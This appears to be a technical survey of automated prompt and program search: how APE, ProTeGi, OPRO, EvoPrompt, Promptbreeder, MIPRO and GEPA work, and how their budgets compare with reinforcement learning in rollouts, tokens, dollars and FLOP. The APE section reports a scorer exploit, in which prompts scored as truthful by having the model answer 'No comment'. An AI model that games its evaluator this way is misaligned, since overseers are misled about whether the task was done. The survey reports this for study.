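# Search budgets in the evolution of prompts, programs and agent scaffolds, compared with reinforcement learning

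## The search loop and the ways to count its cost

A large language model's performance on a task depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on the text it receives. Better results can come from training the weights further or from writing a better instruction or better code around the model. For years people did this writing by hand, but since 2022 researchers have automated much of it. A language model drafts a new version, a program tests it, and the versions that do well become the basis for further drafts. This is text-level search, which improves a system by changing its prompts, programs or scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent) while the weights stay fixed. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which also works by trial and score but changes the weights. Which of the two uses more resources depends heavily on what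 one counts.

### The loop

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in a form that fits most later methods with small changes. The search starts with a handful of prompts and scores each one on a development set of a few hundred examples with known answers. It then repeatedly picks parents from the current prompts, has a language model write a new prompt from them, scores the new prompt, and decides which prompts to keep. After a set number of iterations, it returns the best prompt it has.

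Each prompt the search writes and scores is a candidate. The language model that writes candidates is the proposer, and the procedure that scores them is the evaluator. One run of the system on one example, followed by scoring, is a rollout. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the system labels film reviews as positive or negative. A hand-written instruction reached 93.68% accuracy on the test set. The search found "Examine the movie reviews and classify them as either positive or negative", which reached 95.61%. The two prompts don't make it obvious why one should beat the other, but the search can proceed without an explanation because the evaluator just counts correct labels.

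Methods differ in which candidates they keep. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single current prompt, writes five candidates per iteration, and replaces the prompt only if the best of the five scores higher on validation examples. This is about the simplest form of the loop, and it can get stuck on a prompt that no small edit improves. One version of EvoPrompt pools the new prompts with the old and keeps the top half. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) stores every candidate in an archive and tracks the best program of each type, sorted by features such as complexity. This lets unusual programs survive alongside better ones, since they might lead to better ones later. It also runs several searches in parallel, called islands, and periodically swaps good programs between them.

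The candidate in a search can be a program or an agent's scaffold as well as a prompt. In online bin packing, a task Peng and colleagues use, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The candidate is a short program that rates every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest rating. The evaluator runs the program on 100 sequences of 120 items and compares the number of bins used with a theoretical minimum. This evaluation uses no language model. When the candidate is an agent's scaffold, a rollout means running the whole agent on a task, which can involve dozens of model calls.

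Evolving prompts, programs or agent scaffolds does not change the model's weights, so it works on models available only through a paid API. It also produces text or code that a person can read.

Reinforcement learning runs the same loop on the model's weights. The model answers a question, an evaluator scores the answer, and a training step changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training step favours those that score above the group's average. What the model learns is stored in its weights, which people can't simply read. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training on a token takes about three times as much compute as only reading or writing one. Some variants also run a reward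 model, which grades answers, and a critic, which predicts the score as the answer is being written. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the arithmetic for these networks separately.

### Units of cost

A search budget is the total resources one run uses to propose and evaluate candidates. Papers on program search mostly report it as the number of candidates, which is easy to count. But candidates don't all use the same resources or get the same test. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a system that stops some evaluations partway, so it counts full evaluations and tokens separately. At the same number of full evaluations, the system uses more tokens than ShinkaEvolve, another program-search system, because it uses the evaluation effort it saves to consider additional candidates.

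Rollouts are a finer unit than candidates. If every candidate is run on the same examples, the number of rollouts is the number of candidates times the number of examples. Reinforcement learning also runs and scores attempts, so rollouts are the natural first unit for comparing it with evolutionary search.

Model calls are requests to a language model, either to propose candidates or to evaluate them. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 600 runs and found an average of 1.3 to 1.8 proposing calls per candidate, depending on the method. The averages exceed one because failed attempts need retries and some methods make extra calls to guide the search.

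For prompt search the number of calls follows from the settings. Guo and colleagues give it as

N · T · (1 + |D|)

where N is the population size, T the number of iterations and |D| the number of examples in the development set. Each iteration writes N new prompts, at one call apiece, and then runs each of them on all |D| examples. For their text-classification tasks N = 10, T = 10 and |D| = 200, which gives 10 × 10 × 201 = 20,100 calls. Only 100 of those write prompts. The other 20,000, or 99.5%, test them. So the same run is a search of 100 candidates or of 20,000 rollouts, and both descriptions are correct. (Scoring the ten starting prompts takes another 2,000 calls, which the formula omits.) Guo and colleagues note that APE, an instruction-search method from 2022, has the same count.

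Other loops differ a little in how many calls they use for testing. Kulin and colleagues describe several prompt optimizers in one notation. With five candidates per iteration for both methods, 150 training examples and 100 validation examples, their formulas give 500 test calls per iteration for EvoPrompt and 650 for their own method, which also runs the current prompt on the training examples to find its weak spots. They add that running time depends on the provider's speed and on how many calls run in parallel, which is a good reason not to use hours as the unit.

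Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. Counting tokens accounts for the length of each call, which can vary widely, since one call may carry a single film review and another the source code of several earlier programs. Oved and colleagues found that two methods with equal numbers of candidates could differ by as much as 1.9 times in tokens. They also compared evolved programs with independent sampling, which asks the model for many fresh programs without showing it earlier ones. On Cloudcast, a task about moving data between sites cheaply, evolution with the open-source engine OpenEvolve scored 1.02 times as high as sampling at equal candidates, 1.01 times at equal calls and 0.99 times at equal tokens. The uncertainty on the last figure runs from 0.97 to 1.12, so it doesn't show that sampling is better, but a published win of 2% could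 easily come from the choice of unit.

The dollar cost of a search is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by their price. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utity* (2026) uses the simplest version, which adds input tokens times the input price to output tokens times the output price for each call. At the prices in that paper, a call with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 0.8 cents with GLM-5 and 4 cents with GPT-5.4. The person running the search cares about dollars, but dollar figures go out of date when prices change. Oved and colleagues report tokens and leave readers to multiply by the current rate.

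### Two runs, two rankings

Peng and colleagues' bin-packing runs show how much a comparison between systems can depend on the unit used. In their system, an agent holds one long conversation and tries out ideas with its own test scripts before it submits a candidate. OpenEvolve, their baseline, writes each candidate in a single request. They ran both systems with the same models, and the costs below are averages over five runs.

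| System | Candidates per run | Cost with GLM-5.3-Flash | Cost with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 90 | $4.48 | $1.08 |
| OpenEvolve | up to 180 | $0.69 | $3.06 |

AgenticEvolve uses fewer candidates than the other search. It costs more than six times as much with GLM, but slightly more than a third as much with DeepSeek.

The explanation is that the two systems use different kinds of tokens. AgenticEvolve resends its whole conversation with every request, so across Peng and colleagues' models and tasks it sent 24 to 164 times as many input tokens as OpenEvolve. About 99% of these tokens were cached, meaning that the provider had kept its earlier work on that text and charged less to reuse it. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached tokens, compared with $0.15 for fresh ones, and GLM charges $0.03 per million cached tokens. OpenEvolve's expense comes from its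 output, which was 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request with DeepSeek, most of them reasoning, but only 2,500 to 4,800 with GLM.

With DeepSeek, AgenticEvolve therefore runs half as many candidates, uses at least 24 times as many input tokens, and costs about a third as much. A cost formula with no cache discount would reverse the dollar ranking again. Cached input makes up about a third of AgenticEvolve's cost with DeepSeek, and without the discount that input would cost fifty times as much, bringing the $1.08 run to about $20.

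The choice of cost measure also affects which method looks better. With GLM, AgenticEvolve improves much faster than OpenEvolve per candidate, but the two are nearly level per dollar on bin packing.

### From tokens to FLOP

Prices depend on the seller, so a physical quantity is better for comparing a search with a training run. The usual choice is FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (mostly additions and multiplications) that the hardware performs.

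Reading or writing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a parameter being one of the model's weights. The reason is simple: the model multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_model

Here N is the number of parameters (no longer the population size), n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the length of the text so far and d_model the width of the model. The added term covers attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only those active parameters. A training pass takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, or 6 FLOP per parameter.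 A token that the model writes and then trains on in reinforcement learning therefore takes about 8 FLOP per parameter.

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies the same rule to a search loop, counting prompt and generated tokens together. The rule also works for EvoPrompt. Guo and colleagues report 5.4 million tokens for nine iterations on SST-5, a five-way sentiment task. Nearly all the calls went to Alpaca-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, so the run took about 2 × 7 billion × 5.4 million, or 7.6 × 10^16 FLOP. One V100, a data-centre chip from the late 2010s, would need a little over half an hour to do this at the speed and utilization that Epoch AI assumes.

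The estimate is this reliable because the model is small and open, the prompts are short, and evaluation consists only of the model answering questions. It is less reliable when any of these conditions doesn't hold.

The assumption that attention adds little compute fails for long contexts. In a transformer of standard shape, the attention term equals the 2N term when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Peng and colleagues let their agents' conversations run to several hundred thousand tokens.

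Caching, by contrast, reduces compute. The hardware doesn't reprocess cached tokens, although new tokens still attend to them. If 99% of the input is cached, multiplying all the tokens by 2N greatly overstates the compute.

The sizes of the leading closed models are also mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) bases its estimates on an open model, Kimi K2.6, and notes that little is known about how the closed ones are built. Any FLOP figure for a search that used a closed model could therefore plausibly be off by a factor of several.

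FLOP also differs from chip time, because both arithmetic and memory bandwidth limit a language model's speed (Erdil, 2025, *Inference economics of language models*). When the model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. When it writes, it generates one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time moving weights and stored context out of memory. The 2N rule assigns the same FLOP to each input and output token, but providers charge four to six times as much for output at the DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 prices above.

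The rule also leaves out any evaluator that is not a language model. Peng and colleagues' bin-packing evaluator is an ordinary program limited to 60 seconds per candidate, so evaluating 90 candidates takes at most an hour and a half of processor time and uses no tokens. Omitting that makes little difference. But if the candidate is code for a graphics chip or a recipe for training a neural network, each evaluation ties up an accelerator and may well cost more than the call that wrote the candidate, so a token budget could leave out most of the search's cost.

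### Budget and optimization pressure

All of these units measure the resources a search uses, not optimization pressure, which is how far selection by score moves a system's behaviour from what it would have been without selection. In Oved and colleagues' runs, a search found a scheduling program early and with few resources that scored five times the baseline by placing 3 of 300 transactions, while on a circle-packing task the final doubling of independent samples improved the best score by 0.00%.

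## Early prompt search, 2022 to 2023

Automated prompt search grew out of *Instruction Induction* (2022), in which Or Honovich and colleagues gave a language model a few input-output pairs, presented as a puzzle, and asked it to write the instruction that leads from each input to its output. Earlier work had shown that models could often infer a task from such examples well enough to carry it out on a new input, but Honovich and colleagues wanted the model to describe the task in plain language. The model writes one instruction and the method doesn't test it, so the search budget is one candidate and no rollouts.

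By the end of 2023, a single prompt search could use hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The accuracies below come from models of that period, such as InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so they are a poor guide to how much prompt search improves accuracy with current models. The algorithms and their budgets are still more relevant, because later methods reuse most of the algorithms' components.

### Sampling instructions and filtering them

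Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, added a way to test the instructions a model writes. Their method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), asks the model for many instructions based on examples of the task, runs each one on training questions and returns the highest-scoring one.

Running every instruction on every question would use most of the search budget on poor instructions, so APE first tests them all on a small sample and drops those that score below a threshold. It tests the rest on new questions and repeats the process until only a few remain, which it runs on the whole training set. Zhou and colleagues mostly scored instructions by the share of correct answers. They also tried the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which can distinguish between two instructions that both fail, but it predicted test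 accuracy less well.

APE was tested on 24 small language tasks from *Instruction Induction*, such as making nouns plural or rewriting active sentences as passive ones. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24, and on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. APE also beat the single untested instruction on all 24 *Instruction Induction* tasks. Both methods ask a model for instructions in much the same way, so this gain comes from having more candidates and choosing among them.

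APE reached human level with 64 candidate instructions. Test accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 128, but by less and less. Zhou and colleagues set the default at 50. They also tried rewording the best instructions and testing the new wordings, over several rounds. The overall quality of the pool rose for about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, so by default APE stops after the first batch.

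In an experiment with a larger budget, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 candidate instructions and used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, for at most 20,000 rollouts. Other models graded whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. With the best instructions, over 40% of answers were both, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt. But some instructions scored very high on truthfulness by letting the model decline to answer, since "No comment" counts as true. These instructions are an early example of a scorer exploit, a candidate that gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

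### Editing a prompt from criticism

When APE rewords an instruction, the proposer has no information about what went wrong with the old one. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, supplied it. Their method, ProTeGi, improves a prompt in these steps:

1. It runs the prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors.
2. It shows the model four errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
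3. For each reason, it asks the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem.
4. It asks for two paraphrases of each rewrite.
5. From all the new prompts it picks eight at random to test.

Pryzant and colleagues call the written reasons "gradients", by analogy with the quantity that determines how a training step changes the weights, though their method computes no derivatives. A written reason can lead to a bad rewrite. In one task the model had to spot jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards, and it missed a message that asked about child grooming. The written reason was that the prompt was too narrow, and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was about grooming, which is a different task.

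The evaluator has to filter out such rewrites. ProTeGi uses beam search, keeping the best four prompts after each step and generating eight successors from each. The first step starts from a single prompt and produces 8 candidates, and each of the five later steps produces 32, for a total of 168.

To choose among the candidates, ProTeGi treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts. This is a bandit problem: each test on an example is one pull, and the aim is to find the best machines with few pulls. In the version that worked best, the next test goes to the prompt p with the highest value of

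Q(p) + c · √(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) the number of examples it has run on, t the current round and c a constant, set to 2. The first term favours prompts that have done well. The second is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising candidate doesn't lose its place because of a couple of unlucky examples.

Bandit selection improved results more than doubling the test budget did. On jailbreak detection, it reached an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83 with 25 tests per candidate, while spreading the tests evenly gave 0.77 with either 25 or 50. On a task about spotting false statements by politicians and others, bandit selection scored 0.66 with 25 tests per candidate, compared with 0.61 for an even spread of 50.

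Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. It beat an APE-style search with the same number of successors by 3.9%. Each test set had only 150 examples, so the gain over the starting prompts is much more reliable than the gain over the APE-style search. The starting prompts also left room for improvement, because engineers had deliberately written them in one quick pass.

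### Showing the proposer past scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). At each step, the proposer receives the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, lowest first, and three sample problems. It writes eight new prompts, each meant to score as high as possible, without using written criticism or editing a particular prompt. OPRO then scores the new prompts and adds them to the record.

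The best-known run used Google's PaLM 2-L to answer questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the training sample right. By step 4 it had produced "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and by step 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). At step 107 it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", the standard hand-written prompt of the time.

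Small changes in wording could have large effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on the test set. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that prompt with the standard one, scored 49.4%, lower than either.

BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks. OPRO's prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of them with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with a second model, text-bison.

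Zhou and colleagues had concluded that repeated rounds add little, but Yang and colleagues found the opposite. When the latter group asked for 50 prompts in a single batch, the best on GSM8K was still the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set. Their step-by-step search found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, within its first 48 candidates. The findings probably differ because APE's later rounds only reword good instructions, whereas OPRO's proposer can draw on many prompts and their scores. OPRO's results got worse when Yang and colleagues hid the scores or left out the sample problems.

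OPRO also tried showing its proposer problems that earlier prompts had got wrong, instead of random ones, and found no clear benefit. This seems to conflict with ProTeGi, which relies on errors. But ProTeGi has the model explain the errors before rewriting the prompt, while OPRO's proposer gets them without an explanation.

#### The rollouts in one OPRO run

To save on evaluation, Yang and colleagues scored prompts on a fixed 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The size of the run follows from that:

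- problems per prompt: 0.035 × 7,473 ≈ 262
- rollouts per step: 8 × 262 = 2,096
- rollouts after 11 steps: 23,056
- rollouts after 12 steps: 25,152
- rollouts after the default 200 steps: 419,200

The run therefore passes 24,000 rollouts during its twelfth step, which is the budget of a GRPO run discussed in the next section. The totals are slightly too high if the proposer sometimes repeats a prompt, because a step then yields fewer than eight new ones.

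Most of the improvement came early. The search found "Let's do the math!" after about 12,600 rollouts and "Take a deep breath" after about 224,000. Roughly the last 95% of the rollouts therefore raised test accuracy by about four points.

### Evolving prompts and the instructions that rewrite them

EvoPrompt, the example of a search loop in the previous section, borrows its ways of making new candidates from two older families of algorithms. In the genetic version, the search picks two parents with a probability proportional to their scores:

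probability of prompt i = s_i / (s_1 + … + s_N)

The model then combines the two prompts and changes some of the wording. When the scores are close, this selection rule is nearly random. A prompt with 95% accuracy is only about 12% more likely to become a parent than one with 85%. Guo and colleagues also tried choosing parents purely at random, which lowered accuracy by just over a point on a five-way sentiment task.

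The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. That algorithm scales the difference between two solutions, b and c, by a factor F and adds it to a third, a, to make a new solution y = a + F(b − c). With prompts, the model rewrites only the parts where two prompts differ and works them into the best prompt so far. It then mixes the result with a fourth prompt, and the new prompt replaces the fourth only if it scores higher. The idea is that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should stay. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6% when the model rewrote only the differing parts and 69.9% when it could rewrite everything.

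The gains varied widely between tasks. With the small model Alpaca-7b answering, differential evolution only matched the hand-written instruction on customer reviews, at 91.4%. On the subjectivity task it gained 26 points over the hand-written instruction, which scored 49.75%, about the same as guessing. On BIG-Bench Hard, with GPT-3.5 answering, the average gain over "Let's think step by step" was 3.5 points and the largest was 25.

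EvoPrompt scored higher than APE on the subjectivity task with nearly the same number of tokens. After 15 iterations, in a single run, APE had used 5.66 million tokens and scored 67.2%, while EvoPrompt's differential evolution had used 5.93 million and scored 79.4%. A rival group, Yang and colleagues, got worse results on GSM8K, where they started EvoPrompt from two generic prompts and accuracy fell during the search. They attribute the drop to the lack of sample problems, since EvoPrompt's proposer is given only other prompts and depends on good ones to start from.

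#### Promptbreeder

In all of these methods, people write the instructions that tell the proposer how to make a new prompt, and those instructions stay the same throughout the run. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves the instructions too. It uses task prompts, which go in front of the question, and mutation prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", which tell the model how to change a task prompt.

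Promptbreeder evolves bundles called units of evolution. Each unit holds two task prompts, one mutation prompt, and sometimes a set of worked solutions that reached correct answers. The model gets the question with the first task prompt and writes a continuation, then gets the second task prompt and writes the final answer. The search keeps 50 units. It draws two of them, compares their accuracy on 100 random training questions, and replaces the less accurate one with a changed copy of the other.

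For each change, the search picks at random from nine operators, which fall into five classes:

| Class | How it makes a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model writes a task prompt from the problem description alone, or rewrites an existing one as its mutation prompt directs |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of task prompts, taken from the current population or from earlier winners in the unit's ancestry |
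| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation prompt, which it then applies to the task prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads a solution that reached the right answer and infers an instruction that could have led to it |
| Crossover and context shuffling | A task prompt from another unit replaces the current one, or new worked solutions replace old ones |

The Lamarckian class reuses instruction induction as one of several operators. In the estimation class, Fernando and colleagues left the scores out of the list because, in early trials, the model failed to interpret them and copied existing entries. OPRO depends on including the scores, even though both groups used PaLM 2 models. The two papers don't establish why including scores worked in OPRO but not in those early trials.

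Fernando and colleagues call the system self-referential because it also improves the instructions it uses to improve prompts. An ordinary step uses a mutation prompt M to rewrite a task prompt P, giving P′ = LLM(M + P), where the plus sign joins the two texts. A hypermutation step rewrites M itself, giving M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

The self-reference stops at H, which never changes. People also fixed the nine operators, the contest between pairs, the evaluator and the order of the two task prompts, and the model's weights don't change. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that only the content of the prompts adapts, not the prompting algorithm. Later agents that rewrite their own code can change more of these parts.

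There is some evidence that evolving the mutation prompts helps. When Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential operators one at a time, results got worse in nearly all cases. But the largest benefit came from an operator that rewrites the problem description at the start of the run, before any mutation prompt has evolved.

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. Its winning task prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate-speech task, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, up from 80% with a short hand-written prompt.

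Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO is hard to interpret because the two papers report very different scores for what appears to be the same prompt. On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Fernando and colleagues report 77.9% for APE's prompt, while Yang and colleagues report 58.8%. Differences in set-up between the papers can evidently move a score by 19 points, about five times Promptbreeder's lead.

### Budgets in rollouts

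The published settings allow a comparison of all these searches in one unit. The last column is arithmetic from the other figures.

| Method | Candidates | Examples per candidate | Rounds | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction induction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| APE, on TruthfulQA | 200 | up to 100 | 1 | up to 20,000 |
| ProTeGi | 168 | 12 to 50 | 6 | 3,400 to 9,700 |
| EvoPrompt | 100 | 50 to 200 | 10 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
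| OPRO, on GSM8K | 1,600 | 262 | 200 | 419,000 |
| Promptbreeder | 500 to 750 | 100 | 20 to 30 | 100,000 to 150,000 |

ProTeGi's total includes about 1,300 rollouts used to find errors to criticize. Promptbreeder's total is based on the assumption that both units in every contest run on new questions, and it would be about half as large if the search reused old scores. Each Promptbreeder rollout also takes two model calls.

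Prompt searches were already using 100,000 rollouts or more in 2023. They didn't need a data centre because the rollouts were so short. In most of these methods, a rollout is one call with a brief instruction, a question and an answer of at most a few lines of working. Guo and colleagues used 5.4 million tokens over nine iterations, or about 300 tokens per call. If OPRO's calls were of similar length, its full run on GSM8K would have used about 125 million tokens. Agent rollouts are much longer, so a search over agents could use as many tokens with far fewer rollouts.

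### Training accuracy and test accuracy

A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is tested on 50 questions, chance typically moves each score by about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 14 points too high. When the prompts are tested on the same questions, their errors partly overlap, so the effect is smaller but still present.

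Yang and colleagues found gaps of about this size, with training accuracies often 5 to 20% higher than test accuracies. For BIG-Bench Hard, they scored prompts on a fifth of each task's examples, at most 50. On GSM8K, where they scored prompts on about 262 problems, "Let's do the math!" had a much smaller drop, from 78.2% in training to 76.3% on the test set.

They argue that the gap does little harm if all prompts overfit to a similar degree, because the prompts would still rank in the same order. Scores on a separate validation set rose and fell with the training scores, which supports the argument. Their headline results are probably a little too high, though, because for each pair of models they selected the prompt with the highest test accuracy and reported that same accuracy.

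More search can make a prompt worse. Pryzant and colleagues ran ProTeGi for six steps on four tasks and measured test performance after each step. Performance peaked at around the third step on all four tasks, so about half the search budget was used on steps that didn't help. They suggest that the search was overfitting or had got stuck.

Promptbreeder draws new questions from the whole training set for each contest, so a prompt can't keep winning by fitting one small sample. The random draw also adds noise to each contest. If two prompts are scored on different sets of 100 questions, one with a true accuracy of 80% will beat one at 84% nearly a quarter of the time.

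### Weak proposers

The proposer's ability limits what the search can find. Zhou and colleagues drew 250 instructions from each of eight models and found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, wrote better ones. Small models still produced some good instructions, which APE could find by testing enough candidates. But finding the best prompt cost less with the larger models, despite their higher price per token.

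In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) tested OPRO with much weaker models than those used to develop it. They ran it on GSM8K for 100 iterations, with eight prompts per iteration. In each run, the same model wrote the prompts and answered the questions.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same with two worked examples | Best OPRO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
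| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

With three of the four weaker models, the search ended with a prompt that scored lower than "Let's think step by step", which required no search. The search with Llama 2 70B tried up to 800 candidates and selected "The correlation is present", which scored 11 points lower.

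The results also depended heavily on the prompt that tells the proposer what to do, and people still had to write a good one by hand. With four versions of that prompt, Llama 2 13B's best prompts scored between 10.4% and 31.2%.

With Gemini Pro, OPRO also took Zhang and colleagues 21 hours, compared with 4 for the standard prompt. They report that OPRO used about 267,000 tokens to find its best prompt, but this figure must leave out most of the scoring. Ten iterations alone would involve about 21,000 rollouts. If the figure included them all, each would have about 13 tokens, and a GSM8K problem takes several dozen words just to state.

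Each model in the table both wrote the prompts and answered the questions, so the table can't show which task it did badly. When Zhang and colleagues kept Llama 2 13B as the prompt writer but had Gemini Pro answer, accuracy rose by only 5%, so prompt writing was probably the main problem. EvoPrompt's results fit this reading. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts for Alpaca-7b, which was no stronger than the weaker models in the table, and most of the prompts improved.

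## Prompt optimizers that learn from written feedback

Most of the prompt searches of 2022 and 2023 kept only a score from each rollout and discarded the reasoning behind wrong answers. Even ProTeGi, which showed some errors to its proposer, used most of its rollouts for scoring. Since 2024 researchers have tried to get more improvement from fewer rollouts, first by using fewer for testing and then by having a model read what happened in each one.

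### MIPRO

A system that answers questions from Wikipedia may call the model several times: to write a search query, to write a second query based on what the first one found, and to write the answer. Each kind of call has its own prompt, but the evaluator scores only the final answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show which prompt is to blame. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction PRoposal Optimizer), which optimizes all the prompts of such a system together:

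1. It runs the system on training questions and keeps the runs that score well. The inputs and outputs of each call in those runs become demonstrations, worked examples that can go into that call's prompt.
2. A proposer writes a set of instructions for each prompt. It sees a summary of the dataset, a summary of the system's code, some demonstrations and a tip on style.
3. The search tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small random batches of training examples. A surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts scores from earlier results, picks the next combination to try.
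4. At intervals, the search runs the combination with the best average so far on the whole training set. At the end it returns the best of these fully tested combinations.

A small batch gives little evidence about one combination, but each instruction appears in many combinations, so the surrogate can pool the evidence about it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, small batches allowed about 300 trials with the same number of rollouts as 50 full evaluations. The total was still large, at 25,000 rollouts, because each full evaluation used 500 training examples.

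MIPRO gave the best results on five of seven tasks when the systems ran on Llama-3-8B. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from demonstrations. Accuracy was 36.1% without optimization, 36.8% when MIPRO optimized only the instructions, and 46.4% when it optimized both instructions and demonstrations. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples couldn't convey. In a version of HotpotQA where the required format depended on the type of answer, optimizing instructions alone gave 14.6%, optimizing demonstrations alone 10.4%, and optimizing both 23.3%.

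MIPRO writes all its instructions before it tests any combinations, so it can use the scores to choose among instructions but not to write better ones. MIPROv2, a later version and the main baseline in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), works the same way. As configured there, it writes 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations and then searches among them, which took between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts per task.

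### What a score leaves out

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, but the rollout that produced it may contain pages of reasoning, search results and a compiler's error message. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a language model can learn more from this text than reinforcement learning can from the score alone. In their HotpotQA system, the evaluator also lists the relevant documents still missing after each search. The proposer can use this list to identify which search failed and what that search should have looked for, neither of which it could work out from a score of zero.

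*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) discusses ProTeGi's comparison of written criticism to a gradient. Written criticism and gradients both turn the outcome of a run into a direction for the next change, whereas a search that uses only scores has to try changes to find out which ones help. The paper adds that a written diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient can't, so the extra information helps only if the model reading it can interpret it.

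### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) starts with a system that has simple prompts. It uses training examples to learn from and a separate selection set to compare candidates. The evaluator returns a score and, where possible, an explanation in words. GEPA first runs the starting prompts on the whole selection set. It then repeats these steps until it has used its budget of rollouts:

1. It picks a parent from the candidates that do best on at least one example in the selection set.
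2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training examples and records the trace, which consists of the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each call.
3. It chooses one of the system's prompts, taking them in turn. A reflecting model reads that prompt with the traces, scores and written feedback, and writes a new version.
4. It runs the edited system on the same three examples and discards the edit if the average score hasn't improved.
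5. If the score has improved, it runs the edited system on the whole selection set and adds it to the archive.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

One of the HotpotQA prompts began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long. It explains that the second search should find documents the first one missed. In one of its examples, the summary covers the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, so the query should name the region.

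#### Choosing a parent

Suppose GEPA has run three prompts on three tasks, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

For each task, GEPA lists the prompts with the highest score: A and B for task 1, A for task 2 and C for task 3. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other prompt scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A dominates B, so GEPA removes B. The remaining prompts, A and C, form the Pareto front. A leads on two tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

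B and C have the same average, but only C solves a task that A fails. A search that always edited the best prompt would never build on C.

The rule can also fail to select the prompt with the best average as a parent. A prompt that scores 0.8 on every task never becomes a parent if, for each task, some other prompt scores higher. GEPA would still return it at the end if no other prompt had a higher average.

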